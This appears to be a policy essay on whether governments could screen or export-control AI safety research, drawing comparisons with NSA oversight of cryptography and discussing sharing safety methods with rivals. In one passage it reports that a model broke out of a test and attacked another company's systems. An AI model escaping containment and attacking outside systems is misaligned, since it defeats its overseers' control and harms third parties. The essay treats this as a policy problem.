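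Researchers also collaborate across the borders that a screening scheme would try to stop research from crossing. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had stayed in first place since. Most American safety papers have no foreign authors, so a scheme could still examine a large share of the work before it left the country. But it would be awkward to ask an American author to hold back a paper that a co-author in China already has.

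The government also has no single agency in the position the NSA held on encryption. BIS administers the export rules, a separate centre tests models, and the intelligence agencies have their own interest in cyberattacks. These bodies don't always agree. When BIS announced the November rule, it attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

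Expertise is a related problem. In 1980 the NSA could claim, with some justification, to know more about ciphers than academics did. But many of the people who know most about training and testing frontier models work for the companies that make them. When officials and outside engineers disagreed in June about whether Fable 5 had repaired code or attacked it, nobody in government had authority on the subject comparable to the NSA's on ciphers.

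The number of problem papers is harder to compare because officials would first have to decide what counts as a problem. The NSA had a fairly clear test of whether a paper would make foreign messages harder to read or American ones easier. For AI safety, a narrow test would cover papers that give readers a working attack, and it might flag very few. A broad test would also cover work that could help a rival build a more useful model. That would include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a safety technique that also improved performance, and it might include a good deal of ordinary work on making models reliable.

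Screening would get harder as the field grew. In 1982, the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would be more likely to slip through as commercial interest drew people into cryptography. AI safety attracts far more commercial interest than cryptography did then.

A review scheme could still work for a small, well-defined subject. For instance, officials might ask developers to show them only research on automated attacks against power stations, and a few specialists could read all of it. Such a scheme would not cover most research on safety training and interpretability.

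### Control through a few companies

There are many AI safety researchers, but only a few companies build the most capable models. Leicht argues that this makes AI much easier to control than encryption was. Ciphers escaped control because they could spread easily, whereas frontier AI depends on large data centres, huge investments and the government's goodwill. He also says that the government and the companies increasingly depend on each other. The government needs the companies for strategic and economic reasons, and the companies will accept a great deal of control to stay competitive.

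The June order supports him. PGP kept spreading while prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for almost three years, but Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, and by midnight nobody could use either model.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, draws a nearly opposite lesson, arguing that export controls need a physical bottleneck. An inspector can check the serial number of a missile part and visit the building where a customer stores it. But a customer reaches a hosted model through an account, and can use a virtual private network to make his connection appear to come from somewhere else. An American could also ask the model questions for him and forward the answers.

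Both are partly right. Concentration let the government switch the models off, but it didn't give officials a reliable way to separate Americans from foreigners. Shutting down everyone's access might be acceptable for a weapon, but if the tool repairs software, American hospitals and banks lose its protection along with everyone else.

Chips are the better bottleneck because they are physical and few companies make the best ones. The November rule uses this bottleneck. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest things such as products or videos, but computing that a Chinese company rents to train a misuse filter generally counts towards the rule's limit. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue that service or face restrictions on future exports. The rule could therefore make some protective research in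 China harder, even though nobody has targeted that research.

Concentration helps much less in controlling ideas. A safety method that took a large company months to find may fit on two pages, and an employee who changes jobs can remember it. Companies can slow its spread with secrecy agreements. But once the method appears in a paper, a researcher can often test it on a smaller open model without asking any big developer.

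Leicht thinks governments might overcome even this by using the most advanced AI to monitor everyone else's AI development and track where chips go. That is possible but speculative. It also assumes that the country doing the monitoring stays ahead of everyone else, including foreign laboratories that don't buy its chips or respond to its requests.

Official policy on licensing has been inconsistent. Around the end of May 2026, according to the R Street Institute, President Trump dropped a planned 90-day testing window for frontier models after industry leaders objected. The final executive order asked for 30 days and barred any mandatory licence or pre-clearance for frontier models. About two weeks later, Lutnick required licences for two such models. The main controls of 2025 and 2026 applied to chips, weights and hosted models, and none treated safety research as a separate category, so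 a licence for safety research as such would be new.

Just Security's article on model outputs proposes that officials apply export controls to models' answers, strictly for the most sensitive technologies and more flexibly for other things with both civil and military uses. Officials would also consider whether foreign models can give the same answers. These controls could affect protective work indirectly, but a repair tool would fare better under them than under the June letter, because officials would have to say which answers worried them.

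### Whether to share safety with a rival

When a foreign ministry adopted a good cipher, the ministry gained and the NSA's codebreakers lost, with little effect on anyone else. When a rival makes its AI safer, other countries may benefit too, because its systems are less likely to cause accidents that affect them. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another company. If Chinese developers knew more about containing models, a Chinese model would be less likely to do the same to an American hospital.

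Making a model safer also makes it more usable. Suppose a rival's army has a model that plans supply routes but ignores its instructions in one case out of fifty, so commanders won't trust it. A training method that makes the model follow instructions reliably prevents accidents, but it also gives the army a planning system it can use in a war. Withholding the method leaves the rival with a worse system, which it may use anyway despite the danger.

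The case for withholding is strongest where safety and usefulness come from the same technique. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend withholding in general, but they set out four reasons why a government might:

- The research could push forward dangerous abilities everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader, even if both sides learned the same thing.
- It could expose other secrets. A study of how AI might attack the power grid, for example, may need details of the grid.
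- Joint work could give a hostile partner the chance to plant a hidden weakness or misuse shared computers.

The first two are objections to spreading the knowledge at all, so they also apply to an ordinary published paper. The others mostly arise when people from rival countries work together, and a government can reduce them by choosing the project carefully.

Leicht describes how security officials might extend the argument from models that anyone can download to those on a company's servers. They will ask whether a rival could copy a model from its outputs, or whether a user will get around its filters. Developers can only reply that such things are unlikely or would take time, which he thinks officials will find inadequate. He takes the risks seriously, but he fears that control would concentrate power in the intelligence agencies or in political appointees, and he wants legislators,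 civilian agencies and outside bodies to share it.

The best precedent for sharing comes from nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War (Ding 2024, *Keep your enemies safer*). Bucknall and colleagues give an example from the early 1960s, when the Americans shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. Neither country wanted an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

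That second condition is the difficult one for AI. A misuse filter resembles a permissive action link in that it blocks unauthorised use and is separate from the system it protects. An American developer could explain how to build one without handing over its own filter's weights or its main model. The rival would have to train a filter for its own system, and attackers would have less to practise on than if the developer published its filter. The comparison is imperfect because a government could train the same sort of filter to block political questions.

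Safety training is much less like a lock because it changes the model itself. A developer can't easily teach the part that prevents accidents without also teaching the part that makes the model more useful. A method aimed at one narrow danger might be an exception. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share techniques that stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, if sharing them lowers the overall risk and reveals no sensitive information.

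Their paper compares four areas in which rivals might cooperate and finds two easier than the others. One is verification, which means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer says it used to train a model. Knowing how to check that figure probably doesn't help anyone build a better model. But inspectors inside a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the checking system that let it cheat. The paper suggests developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders who find faults.

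The other is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or agreed standards for protecting weights. These mostly record what both sides already know. There is a precedent in cryptography, where countries have worked together on international encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret. American export rules, the EAR, also exclude certain information that people release for work on standards. But countries sometimes push standards that favour their own companies, so an agreed standard may not benefit everyone equally.

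Bucknall and colleagues see more difficulty in shared infrastructure and in testing models for dangerous abilities. A computer that runs safety experiments can also train a more dangerous model. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain information that a government wants to keep from a rival. Some shared testing software avoids this problem by providing only a general framework, and each country can add its own secret questions.

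These are judgements about risk, and the paper doesn't measure how much safety each kind of cooperation would bring. A government could agree with all of them and still decide that an exchange was worth the risk because it might prevent a terrible accident. The NSA at least knew which foreign messages it stood to lose, but an official deciding whether to share a method for containing AI has to guess how likely the rival is to have an accident without it, how far the damage would spread, and whether the rival's researchers will soon find the method anyway.
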